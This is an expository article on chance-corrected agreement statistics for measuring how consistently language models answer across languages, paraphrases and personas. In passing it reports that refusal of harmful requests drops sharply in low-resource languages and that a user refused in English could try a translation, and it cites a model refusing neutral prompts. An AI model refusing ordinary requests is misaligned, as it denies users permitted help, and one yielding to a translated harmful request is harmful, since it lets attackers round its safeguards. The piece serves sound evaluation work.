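# Chance-corrected measures of behavioral consistency in model evaluations

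## Consistency tests and the idea of agreement beyond chance

A consistency test checks whether a language model gives the same answer when a question changes only in ways that should not matter. For example, an evaluator asks a model the same questions in two languages or two wordings and calculates the percentage of answers that match. Some answers would match by chance even if the two sets were unrelated, a problem statisticians described in the 1950s while studying agreement between people who sort the same material into categories. The usual remedy is to estimate the chance matches and subtract them, but there are several ways to make the estimate, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

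"Consistency" has no settled meaning in this field. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other, and some papers that gave no definition. They limit their survey to behavioral consistency, which they relate to the predictability of behavior in psychology. The three tests below all concern consistency in that sense.

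### The same question, asked differently

The first test changes the language of the prompt. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked two commercial models to complete 4,900 English sentences about social groups, along with machine translations of them into Swahili. One template was "A [group] is known for...", or "[group] anajulikana kwa..." in Swahili. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nothing in either language, which Zhang and colleagues consider the proper response because the templates are neutral and don't ask for anything harmful.

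A second test changes the wording within one language. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them without altering the conflict. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?", where "AITA" is short for "am I the asshole", became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Four models then decided who was to blame. Trivial edits, such as an added remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, because the models gave differing verdicts on between 4% and 13% of the dilemmas, depending on the model, when given the same text three times. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's idiom, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

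A third kind of test assigns the model a persona. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, told models to play 100 personas, including "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora", and to rate from 0 to 5 the statement "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." They asked each persona each question ten times. The ten ratings from one persona should be close together, but ratings from different personas need not be, since a tour guide and a police officer may well differ about authority. Changing the persona tests consistency only when the evaluator believes the persona should make no difference, as with a request for help making a weapon.

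A *variant* is one version of an item, whether it differs in language, wording or persona or is a repeated run. A mismatch between variants counts against the model only if the question is the same in each, which has to be checked. Native speakers who reviewed Zhang and colleagues' Swahili prompts found systematic errors, including a literal translation of "mixed-race" where Swahili has its own word. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and judged that all kept the core conflict, though six failed some other check, for example because a sentence was awkwardly placed.

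### Why evaluators want stability, and what it leaves open

People who evaluate alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, often have to generalize from a limited set of prompts. That generalization fails if the model's behavior changes with the form of the prompt. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that refusal of harmful requests, averaged over three model families, fell from 87.9% in languages with plenty of training text to 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in languages with little. An evaluator who tested only in English would have seen a fairly safe model, and a user refused in English could try translating the request.

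When moral advice is inconsistent, the person who asks for it bears the consequences. Of the verdicts that changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited the dilemmas, 58% switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them. Newer models may be more consistent under plain paraphrase. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent model families gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of ten paraphrase pairs, with and without extended reasoning. With only ten pairs, however, the uncertainty is roughly 20 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank the models.

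A stable model is not necessarily a correct one. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to argue moral questions by rewarding its own arguments. Reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the model's judgment hardly became more independent. Its rate of moral sycophancy, meaning how often it sided with the narrator whichever party told the story, fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%.

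High stability can also be uninformative, because a model that recommended the same treatment for every patient would pass any test of rewording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) includes a control for this. When clinical dilemmas were reworded at five levels of intensity, three frontier models changed their decisions in fewer than 9% of trials on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 3% seen when the wording was simply repeated. When the content was reversed, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred B, the rate of change rose sharply, showing that the models were responding to what the text said. Most consistency tests have no such control, so the score itself has to distinguish a model that answers each question consistently from one that gives the same answer to everything.

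### Treating variants as raters

Researchers who hire people to label texts face a similar problem. They give the same texts to two or more people, called raters or coders, and check whether the labels agree. If they don't, either somebody is wrong or the labeling scheme doesn't suit the material. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, apply this method to language models. They run one prompt up to 30 times on the same texts and treat each run as a rater, then paraphrase the prompt and treat each paraphrase as a rater. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) does the same with models that take spoken questions. One model answers each item under different settings of a single variable, and its answers serve as the ratings.

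Treating two wordings of a prompt as two raters has a precedent. The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes on the standard statistic, opens with 94 schoolchildren who answered "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?" once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The two ways of asking take the place of the two raters, and the answers matched for 86 of the children.

For two variants and two possible answers, the whole result fits in a table with four cells. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 requests to a model in English and in Swahili and records whether it refuses. The counts here are invented:

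| | Refuses in Swahili | Complies in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuses in English** | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| **Complies in English** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two matching cells, 65 and 15, add up to 80, so *raw agreement* is 80%. The totals at the edges are the *marginals*, the overall answer frequencies for each variant. The model refuses 80% of the requests in English and 70% in Swahili, so the *base rate* of refusal across both languages is 75%. The marginals do not determine how often the answers to individual requests match across languages, and with these marginals raw agreement could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

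### Matches that chance would produce

Suppose that two variants each refuse 90% of requests, and that knowing which requests one refuses doesn't help predict which the other will refuse. Both refuse 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of requests and both comply with 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If each refused half the requests instead, they would agree on 0.25 + 0.25 = 50% by chance. A raw agreement of 82% is therefore no better than chance at the first refusal rate, but well above chance at the second.

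The number of possible answers also affects how often raters agree by chance. Two raters who choose evenly and at random agree half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give both effects as reasons why raw percentages from different studies aren't comparable. Evaluators of language models often face this problem, because one test records refusal or compliance while another, like the Reddit study, allows five verdicts.

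The correction starts from an estimate of *chance agreement*, the agreement that some stated model of unrelated answering would produce. Whatever that figure is, the distance from it up to 1 is the room left for agreement of a more interesting kind. The corrected score is the share of that room which the observed answers fill:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

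In the invented table, multiplying the marginals gives a chance agreement of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so the score is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. Other ways of estimating chance agreement give different scores for the same hundred requests. For the schoolchildren, multiplying the marginals gives a chance agreement of 57.2%, and the raw agreement of 91.5% becomes a score of 0.80.

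Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions around the dilemma, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict. They found 67.6% agreement between their structured formats, with a chance-corrected value of 0.55. This raw agreement is 12 points lower than in the invented table, but the corrected value is higher. The two published figures imply chance agreement of only about 28%, as one would expect with several verdicts in use.

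A score of 1 means that the variants matched on every item. Anything short of a perfect match yields a corrected score below the raw one, because the formula subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 means that the variants matched exactly as often as unrelated answers would, which can still be often. In the Swahili experiment, GPT-5.2's responses matched on whether it refused in 4,731 of 4,900 prompt pairs, or 96.6%. Since it never refused in Swahili, chance agreement calculated from the marginals is also 96.6%, and the corrected score is 0. The University of York notes give an artificial example: one observer says "no" to 80 subjects out of 100, another says "no" to everybody, and they match on 80% while using "different and unrelated strategies".

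It is debatable whether 0 is a fair score for GPT-5.2. The score reflects that the Swahili answers carry no information about which English prompts the model would refuse, but not that the mismatches were few and all ran in the same direction. Gemini refused none of the same prompts in either language, so its observed and chance agreement are both 1 and its score is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

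Negative scores mean fewer matches than chance would give, as when a model tends to refuse in one language what it accepts in the other. If the variants never match, the score is −1 when each refuses half the time, but only −0.22 when one refuses 90% of requests and the other refuses only the remaining 10%. The size of a negative value is a poor guide to how bad the disagreement is, and only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning, according to the University of York notes.

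### Where the formula came from

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published the first of the modern coefficients in 1954, in a paper on survey questions with a limited choice of answers. William Scott introduced pi in 1955, and Jacob Cohen introduced kappa, which became the best known, in 1960. Artstein and Poesio show that all three use the formula above and differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. By the end of the century, researchers had extended kappa in so many ways that Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) devoted a full review, *Beyond kappa*, to the extensions.

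In 1971, Joseph Fleiss extended chance-corrected agreement to larger groups of raters. He measured agreement on an item as the share of all pairs of raters who chose the same label. If four of five raters agree, six of the ten pairs match. Fleiss called his coefficient kappa, which still causes confusion because it extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. An evaluator who reports "kappa" across eleven languages has almost certainly used a coefficient derived from pi. Computational linguists adopted these measures after Jean Carletta recommended them in 1996, well before anyone needed to test whether a chatbot's answers were consistent.

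### A strain in the analogy

If two doctors read the same X-ray and agree that a bone is broken, their agreement is some evidence that it is, because they are separate people. It is not proof, since human raters can share a prejudice. Variants of a prompt, however, are inputs to one system, and the question may have no correct answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that correctness is undefined for questions such as whether spousal love is conditional, or whether the narrator was wrong to say so, so nobody can dismiss a changed verdict as random error around the right answer. Barrie and colleagues call runs and paraphrases only "partial analogues" of human raters.

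Sharing one system also limits what the variants' agreement can prove. Twenty paraphrases that all draw the same verdict are good evidence that the model is stable, but much weaker evidence that the verdict is right than agreement among twenty separate readers would be. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) addresses a related problem. It treats languages as raters of how difficult test questions are, and tests whether similarity among the European languages had inflated the overall agreement. Removing all six Indo-European languages from a set of eleven on a mathematics test moved agreement from 0.544 to 0.560 on a scale from 0 to 1, under the simplest model of difficulty, so those languages had not inflated it. This check doesn't cover the similarity that comes from sending every language to the same model, whose mistakes may carry over from one language to the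 next.

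## Raw consistency scores and what they count

Many evaluators report consistency scores without correcting for chance. These scores differ in what has to match between variants: the top answer, the ranking of several answers, the set of questions the model gets right, or the probabilities behind the answers. Each score has a *floor*, the value that unrelated answers would produce on average. For raw agreement, the floor is chance agreement.

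### The same top answer

The simplest consistency score for two languages is raw agreement, the share of questions on which the model's top choice is the same in both. Matching wrong answers count as much as matching right ones. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated this score for *MUBENCH*, a benchmark that asks the same questions in 61 languages, and averaged the results over all pairs of languages.

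With k equally likely options, the agreement expected by chance is 1/k, or a tenth with ten options. If the model favors some options and chooses the k options with frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on in both languages, chance agreement rises to p₁² + p₂² + ⋯ + pₖ².

In MultiNLI, one of the tests in the benchmark, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Of the 24 models that Han and colleagues tested, gemma-3-1b-pt, a small Google model, had the highest consistency, 86.2%, but the lowest accuracy, 32.7%, which is about what guessing among three labels would achieve. Babel-83B, a far larger model, had a consistency of 85.2% and got 85.3% of the questions right. A model that ignored the sentences and chose one label 93% of the time in every language would match itself on about 86% of questions, so the small model's consistency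 is what one would expect from a strong preference for one label and no understanding of the sentences.

Low accuracy with high consistency doesn't always have that explanation. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 26.3% of the time, again close to guessing, but its top choices matched across languages on 47.7% of questions, well above the floor of 25%. A favorite label can't explain the difference because the options are different phrases each time. The model may have the same misconceptions in many languages. It may also prefer commonly worded options, since Han and colleagues had it choose by the probability of each option's text.

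The scoring method also complicates comparisons between models. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a consistency of 47.5% and Google's gemma-3-27b-pt 73.7%, although GPT-4o was much more accurate. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's correct answers overlap less across languages. But GPT-4o had to write out its answer, while the Google model's choice came from the probabilities it assigned to the options, so the procedure may explain part of the gap.

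### More than two variants

When an item is asked in several paraphrases or languages, an evaluator can average the matches over pairs of variants or require every answer to be the same. Elazar and colleagues introduced the *average pairwise match* for paraphrases in 2021. It counts matching pairs of variants the same way Fleiss counted matching pairs of raters. The *unanimity rate* is the share of items on which all variants get the same answer.

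Two models can have the same pairwise score but very different unanimity rates. Suppose that each question is asked in eight wordings, and one model gives the same answer under exactly seven of them. For every question, 21 of the 28 pairs of answers match, so the model's pairwise score is 75% and its unanimity rate is 0. A second model is unanimous on nine of every sixteen questions and splits four against four between two answers on the other seven. Its pairwise score is also 75%, but its unanimity rate is 56%.

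The two scores also differ in the value expected by chance. If each of n variants independently gives an answer such as "refuse" with probability p, all n match with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected pairwise match is p² + (1 − p)², regardless of the number of variants.

| Variants | Pairwise match, 50% base rate | Unanimity, 50% base rate | Pairwise match, 90% base rate | Unanimity, 90% base rate |
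|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

If p is a model's accuracy, the pairwise formula also gives the minimum paraphrastic consistency, which is the chance that the model gets two wordings of a question both right or both wrong.

Adding a language to a test can lower the unanimity rate but never raise it, because answers that already differ will still differ after another is added. This makes the rate hard to compare between studies with different numbers of languages. It can still be the better choice when a single exception can cause harm, as with harmful requests, where an attacker needs only one language in which the model complies. The evaluator then has to separate unanimous refusal from unanimous compliance, since the rate counts both.

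### The same ranking of candidates

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) proposed RankC, a score that compares how a model ranks candidate answers in two languages, rather than only its top answer. Qi and colleagues gave models unfinished sentences such as "Steve Jobs worked for", with candidate answers that included Apple, Nintendo and Berlin, and ranked the candidates by the probability the model assigned to each. An earlier measure had counted only overlapping correct predictions, and they wanted to count consistent mistakes as well.

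For each position j, the evaluator takes the top j candidates in both languages and calculates the share that appears in both lists, written P@j. RankC is a weighted average of these shares:

RankC = sum over j of wⱼ × P@j, where wⱼ = e^(N − j) / (sum over k of e^(N − k))

Here N is the number of candidates, and each weight is about 37% of the one before it. With three candidates the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If two languages agree on the first candidate but swap the second and third, P@1 is 1, P@2 is one half and P@3 is 1, so the score is 0.88. If they swap the first and second instead, P@1 is 0 and the score drops to 0.33. P@N is always 1 because both complete lists contain every candidate, so RankC never reaches zero, and exactly opposite rankings of three candidates still score 0.21.

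When the rankings are random, the top j of N candidates in one language share on average j/N of their members with the top j in the other. The expected score is therefore the weighted average of j/N, which is 47% with three candidates, 38% with four, 31% with five and 16% with ten. Qi and colleagues used an average of 9.71 candidates per question in their 17-language test, and the multilingual model BLOOM-3b averaged 25% over the language pairs. Random rankings would score about 16%, so BLOOM-3b was roughly a tenth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

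*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses RankC to evaluate a training method that brings a model's answers in different languages closer together. It covers three tests with different numbers of candidate answers: MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, has four; XCSQA, which tests common sense, has five; and BMLAMA, Qi and colleagues' set of factual sentences, has about ten. The table gives consistency with English before the extra training and, in brackets, the same score as a share of the distance from the floor to 1.

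| Model | MMMLU (4 options) | XCSQA (5 options) | BMLAMA (about 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.49) | 0.42 (0.31) |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.74 (0.58) | 0.58 (0.40) | 0.42 (0.31) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.61 (0.37) | 0.60 (0.42) | 0.41 (0.30) |

For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference between the first two tests nearly disappears after the chance floor is subtracted. Llama3.1-8B has a slightly higher raw score on MMMLU than on XCSQA, but the order reverses after the correction. All three models are still least consistent on BMLAMA, though by a smaller margin than in the raw scores.

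Improvements from training can be distorted in the same way. Liu and colleagues report that the gains were largest on BMLAMA. Qwen2.5-14B gained 15.4 points on BMLAMA and 12.6 on MMMLU. As a share of the distance from each benchmark's floor to 1, those gains are 18% on BMLAMA and 20% on MMMLU, so the order reverses again for this model.

Random rankings are a lenient standard, because a model can have preferences that have nothing to do with the question. In MMMLU and XCSQA the candidates are the letters of the options, so a model that favored A in every language would beat the calculated floor whatever the question. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) includes a control for such preferences. The paper compares a model's predictions for an English sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with its predictions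 when the name "Paris" is in another language. It uses a version of RankC that covers the top five predictions from the model's whole vocabulary, so random rankings would score practically zero. As a baseline, it removes the name altogether. For Arabic and Tamil, scores in the models' inner layers were often close to this baseline. Much of the overlap may come from the words "is the capital of", which already point to a country.

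### Questions right in both languages

Open questions may have no list of candidates to rank. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages about topics of local interest, and had people translate the non-English ones into English. They considered it impractical to judge whether wrong answers in two languages meant the same thing, so they took the questions a model got right in at least one of the two languages and calculated the share it got right in both.

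This score depends heavily on accuracy. If a model is right with probability a in one language and b in the other, and the results are independent, the expected overlap is ab / (a + b − ab). This is 0.33 when both accuracies are 50% and 0.82 when both are 90%. The accuracies also limit the maximum score, since complete overlap is possible only if they are equal.

The best models reached an overlap of 0.46. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 34% of questions correctly in the local language and 28% of the same questions in English. Those averages imply a floor of about 0.18 and a ceiling of about 0.82. The model clearly had some of the same knowledge in both languages, although part of the overlap would arise because some questions are easier than others. Hupkes and Bogoychev take the figure as evidence of poor transfer between languages. The ceiling supports their interpretation, because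 the difference in accuracy alone would have allowed far more overlap.

A rise in this score can be hard to interpret at higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured the same overlap on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in English and Chinese. After their training, the overlap for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 84.7% to 86.9%, but accuracy also rose in both languages, and the floor rose from 75.9% to 79.2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the overlap rose by 1.5 points and the floor by 2.5. Neither model's correct answers became noticeably more aligned than expected from its higher accuracy. On MMMLU, Qwen's overlap rose by 3.4 points and its floor by 2.4, a modest improvement of 1 point relative to the floor.

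### Distances between probabilities

An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can compare them directly. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) did this with about 8,000 questions on topics from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. It compared a model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, across four languages, and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question.

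For each set of answers they found the central distribution, the one closest to all the others, and averaged the distances from it. Their measure builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as two distributions put their probability on different answers. A higher score therefore means less consistency. The maximum is about 0.46 with two possible answers and 0.56 with three. (These values correspond to the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms.)

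With this distance, higher values mean less consistency, so a good model should score below the value for unrelated answers. If a model puts all its probability on one of two answers, the distance between two variants is 0 when their answers match and 0.46 when they differ. For unrelated answers, the average distance is 0.46 × 2p(1 − p), where p is the base rate of one answer. This is 0.23 at a 50% base rate and 0.08 at 90%.

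The distance also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another. Its top answer has flipped, but the distance is only about 0.07. A model that put 50% on each answer to every question would score 0, the best possible score.

This matters for two of Moore and colleagues' main findings. They report that base models, trained only to predict text, are more consistent than versions fine-tuned for chat. Across related questions on a topic, the average distance was 0.12 for the base version of Llama 3 and 0.19 for the chat version. The base model may have had steadier views, or it may have spread its probability more evenly across the answers. They also found large models at least as consistent as people, whose average on the same kind of test was 0.29. However, a person's answer counts as a probability of 0 or 1, so every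 change of answer adds the full distance, whereas a model that gives the answers similar probabilities can switch its preferred answer and add little.

The questions had uneven base rates. "Yes" expressed support for the topic in 94% of the questions on uncontroversial American topics and 65% of those on controversial ones. A model that always said yes would therefore appear more consistent on the uncontroversial topics, and Moore and colleagues did find more consistency there. Yes-saying can't fully explain the difference, because it also appeared between paraphrases of a single question.

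Liu and colleagues have since defined consistency by the distance between two distributions of answers. The first is the model's answers to a prompt in one language. The second comes from translating the prompt into another language, sampling an answer in that language and translating it back. The definition allows an adjustment for how concentrated the probabilities are, which can differ greatly between languages even when the model knows the answer in both. One version of Gemma 3 12B gave "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" and 0.13 after the German equivalent. Calculating the distance would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text, so in practice they use RankC instead.

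### Which comparisons the floors spoil

A floor matters little if it is the same for everything being compared. The floor for random rankings depends only on the number of candidates, so subtracting it doesn't change the order of models on a single test. But neither raw scores nor gains are comparable between a test with four options and one with ten. The same is true of unanimity rates over five languages and over eight.

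Differences in base rate or accuracy are easier to overlook, because they can arise between two models that answered the same questions. Suppose an evaluator sends two models a mix of harmful and harmless requests, each in five wordings. One model refuses 90% of the time and is unanimous on 62% of the requests, while the other refuses half the time and is unanimous on 40%. If each model's answers to the five wordings were unrelated, the first would still be unanimous on 59% of the requests and the second on only 6%, so the second is further above chance despite its lower score. Keeping the questions, options and variants fixed doesn't remove this difference in chance levels, so the evaluator has to estimate each model's level from its own answers.

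### When the answers are free text

All these scores depend on deciding whether two answers are the same, which takes judgment when the answers are free text. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, give the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which share no words but mean much the same. They kept the average over pairs but replaced the test for identical text with a similarity judge, usually another language model.

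The choice of judge determines what the score counts. Raj and colleagues tried separate judges to check whether two answers paraphrase each other, whether one implies the other, and whether they contradict each other. For one of their questions, "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", the answers "nothing" and "they pass through you" don't contradict each other, but a strict paraphrase judge might treat them as different. Under the paraphrase judge, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 53.9% when the wording of the questions changed and 82.1% when only the sampling randomness changed.

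Raj and colleagues also clustered the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the clusters, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over them. The entropy is 0 when all answers fall in one cluster. Its maximum is 2 bits with four answers and 3 bits with eight, so it also depends on the number of variants.

Moore and colleagues used Llama 3 as a judge to decide which side each open-ended answer took, and its decisions agreed well with those of two other models. Once the answers have labels, the floors for top answers apply. If a judge instead scores similarity directly, no formula gives the floor, but the evaluator can estimate it by having the judge compare answers to different questions.

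In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such judges see similarity as people do, using ratings from 2,976 participants. They generated ten responses to each of 100 prompts with three small open models. Half the prompts were questions about short stories, and half came from real conversations with chatbots. Each participant rated the similarity of five pairs of responses on a six-point scale, for a total of 14,880 ratings. For each pair, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest.

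They then compared people's average ratings with four automatic similarity scores. Over all pairs, the rank correlations were between 0.71 and 0.75. The best score was USE, which turns each response into a vector of numbers and compares the vectors. Correlations were lower on real conversations, ranging from 0.51 to 0.70 depending on the model and the score. On the story questions, they were above 0.8 for two of the three models. An evaluator who validates a similarity score on tidy questions may therefore overestimate how well it works on the prompts people send.

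Averaging a response's similarity to the nine others raised the correlation for USE to 0.80. A combination of 16 statistics from the model's own token probabilities did about as well without comparing the texts. Wu and colleagues still consider the automatic methods imperfect, so they recommend more evaluation by people. The responses were short, about 53 tokens on average, so the results may not carry over to long answers. The participants also didn't fully agree with one another, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 even after the most extreme ratings were dropped.

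## Four ways to estimate chance agreement

Any estimate of chance agreement depends on an assumption about what unrelated answers would look like. Menzner and Leidner (2026) caution in *Multi-Label Agreement* that the word "chance" can obscure this. With two possible answers, the four main assumptions in use lead to similar scores if a model refuses about half of all requests, but to very different scores if it refuses nearly all of them.

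This invented example shows the difference. An evaluator sends a model 100 requests, each in two wordings, A and B, and records whether the model refuses each version.

| | Refuses under B | Complies under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuses under A** | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| **Complies under A** | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| **Total** | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The answers match on 90 requests, so raw agreement is 0.90.

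### Equal, pooled and separate frequencies

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's *S index* treats all answers as equally likely. With two possible answers, chance agreement is 0.50, and the score is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. It is also called the G-index and, when there are two possible answers, PABAK.

The chance term of the S index depends only on the number of possible answers, not on how often the model gives each one. Suppose the evaluator adds a third category, "partial refusal", and none of the 200 answers falls into it. Chance agreement drops from a half to a third and the score rises to 0.85, although the model's answers haven't changed.

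*Scott's pi* estimates chance agreement by pooling all 200 answers, of which 180 are refusals, and calculating how often two random draws would match. That gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a score of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The estimate assumes that both wordings share one general tendency to refuse and that the content of the request makes no difference. *Fleiss' kappa* uses the same chance term for any number of variants.

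*Krippendorff's alpha* also pools the answers but draws the second answer without putting the first back. After one refusal is drawn, 179 of the remaining 199 answers are refusals. Chance agreement is 0.819 and the score is 0.447, compared with 0.444 for pi. In general, the expected number of mismatches grows by a factor of n / (n − 1), where n is the total number of answers. The increase is half a percent for 200 answers and about 5% for 20, so the difference matters only in very small tests. Evaluators have better reasons to choose alpha, such as its ability to handle missing answers.

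*Cohen's kappa* uses a separate refusal rate for each wording. The model refuses 91% of requests under A and 89% under B, so unrelated answers would match on a proportion 0.91 × 0.89 + 0.09 × 0.11 = 0.8198 of requests. The score is 0.445. With two possible answers, Cohen's chance term is smaller than Scott's by half the squared difference between the two refusal rates. Here the rates differ by 2 percentage points, so the chance terms differ by 0.0002.

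Kappa and pi therefore differ noticeably only when one variant refuses much more often than the other. The choice between them then depends on what the variants are. If an evaluator has drawn two paraphrases from a large set, the labels A and B are arbitrary, so it is natural to assume a shared refusal rate, as pi does. English and Swahili versions of a prompt are not interchangeable, and each may have its own refusal rate, which kappa allows for.

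With more than two variants, the S index still needs only the number of categories, and the pooled coefficients need only the overall answer frequencies. Cohen's kappa is harder to extend, but in 1980 Anthony Conger proposed a version that averages the calculation over all pairs of raters.

### Random answers on part of the items

Pi and kappa treat every answer as a possible product of chance. Gwet rejected that idea in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), assuming instead that chance agreement requires at least one rater to answer at random, and that this happens on only some of the items, though nobody can tell which. On this account, raters know the right answer to all other items and give it, as when two doctors both see an obvious fracture.

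The chance term of Gwet's coefficient, *AC1*, follows from these premises in three steps. Let R be the event that at least one of two variants answers at random, and G the event that their answers match. Chance agreement is the probability that both happen:

P(G and R) = P(G given R) × P(R)

The first step is to find P(G given R). Gwet assumes that a random answer is equally likely to be either of the two possible answers. If both variants answer at random, they both refuse a quarter of the time and both comply a quarter of the time, so they match half the time. If only one answers at random, it matches the other half the time. Either way, P(G given R) = 1/2.

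The second step is to estimate P(R), which nobody can observe directly. Gwet infers it from how evenly the answers are split. Let p be the pooled refusal rate, and count each refusal as 1 and each compliance as 0. The variance of these numbers is p(1 − p). It can't exceed 1/4, the value for pure coin flipping. Gwet takes the ratio of the actual variance to this maximum as the estimate:

P(R) ≈ p(1 − p) / (1/4) = 4p(1 − p)

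Multiplying the two results completes the derivation:

chance agreement = 1/2 × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

In the example, p is 0.9, so the estimated probability of random answering is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. Half of the randomly answered requests would produce a match, so chance agreement is 0.18. AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

With two possible answers, AC1's chance term (0.18 here) is 1 minus Scott's (0.82). Menzner and Leidner point this out but warn against treating the two figures as estimates of the same thing. Scott's 0.82 is how often the answers would match if none of them depended on the request. AC1's 0.18 is the share of all requests on which the answers match by luck, given that most answers involve no luck.

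For q possible answers with pooled frequencies p₁ to p_q, the formula becomes:

chance agreement = (1 / (q − 1)) × sum over k of pₖ(1 − pₖ)

This estimate equals 1/q, the chance term of the S index, if the model uses all answers equally often. It shrinks toward 0 as one answer increasingly dominates.

The second step of the derivation is the most doubtful. An even split in a model's answers suggests guessing only if the right answers are unevenly split. Suppose a test contains 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and a model refuses exactly the harmful ones. Its refusal rate is 50%, so the formula estimates that it answered every request at random. Gwet's own analysis shows that AC1 underestimates agreement most, by up to about 17 percentage points, when the trait being rated is present in about half the cases.

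Gwet also tested the coefficients in a simulation. Two raters classified between 20 and 100 subjects, each with a 95% chance of having the trait. In the first setting, both raters guessed 5% of the time. In the second, one of them guessed 20% of the time instead. Averaged across 500 samples for each setting and sample size, AC1 was no more than about 2% below the true value. The S index was 4% to 12% below, and pi and kappa were 32% to 63% below. But the simulated raters guessed by coin flip and were otherwise always right, as the derivation of AC1 assumes, so the results show how well AC1 works when its assumptions hold.

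A language model could easily violate the coin-flip assumption. If it refuses whenever it is unsure, its arbitrary answers will mostly be refusals. If two wordings each draw a refusal 90% of the time, regardless of the request, pi and kappa are both 0, but the S index is 0.64 and AC1 is 0.78. Menzner and Leidner note this weakness of S and AC1 and cite an objection by Vach and Gerke that AC1 replaces kappa's underlying model rather than repairing it.

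### From "moderate" to "almost perfect"

The six measures give the following results for the same hundred requests. The last column uses a verbal scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977 for interpreting kappa.

| Measure | What unrelated answering would look like | Chance agreement | Score | Verbal label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | No assumption | – | 0.90 | – |
| Gwet's AC1 | Coin flips on some of the requests | 0.18 | 0.88 | Almost perfect |
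| S index | All answers equally likely | 0.50 | 0.80 | Substantial |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Draws from one pool, without replacement | 0.819 | 0.45 | Moderate |
| Cohen's kappa | Each wording has its own refusal rate | 0.820 | 0.45 | Moderate |
| Scott's pi | Both wordings share one refusal rate | 0.820 | 0.44 | Moderate |

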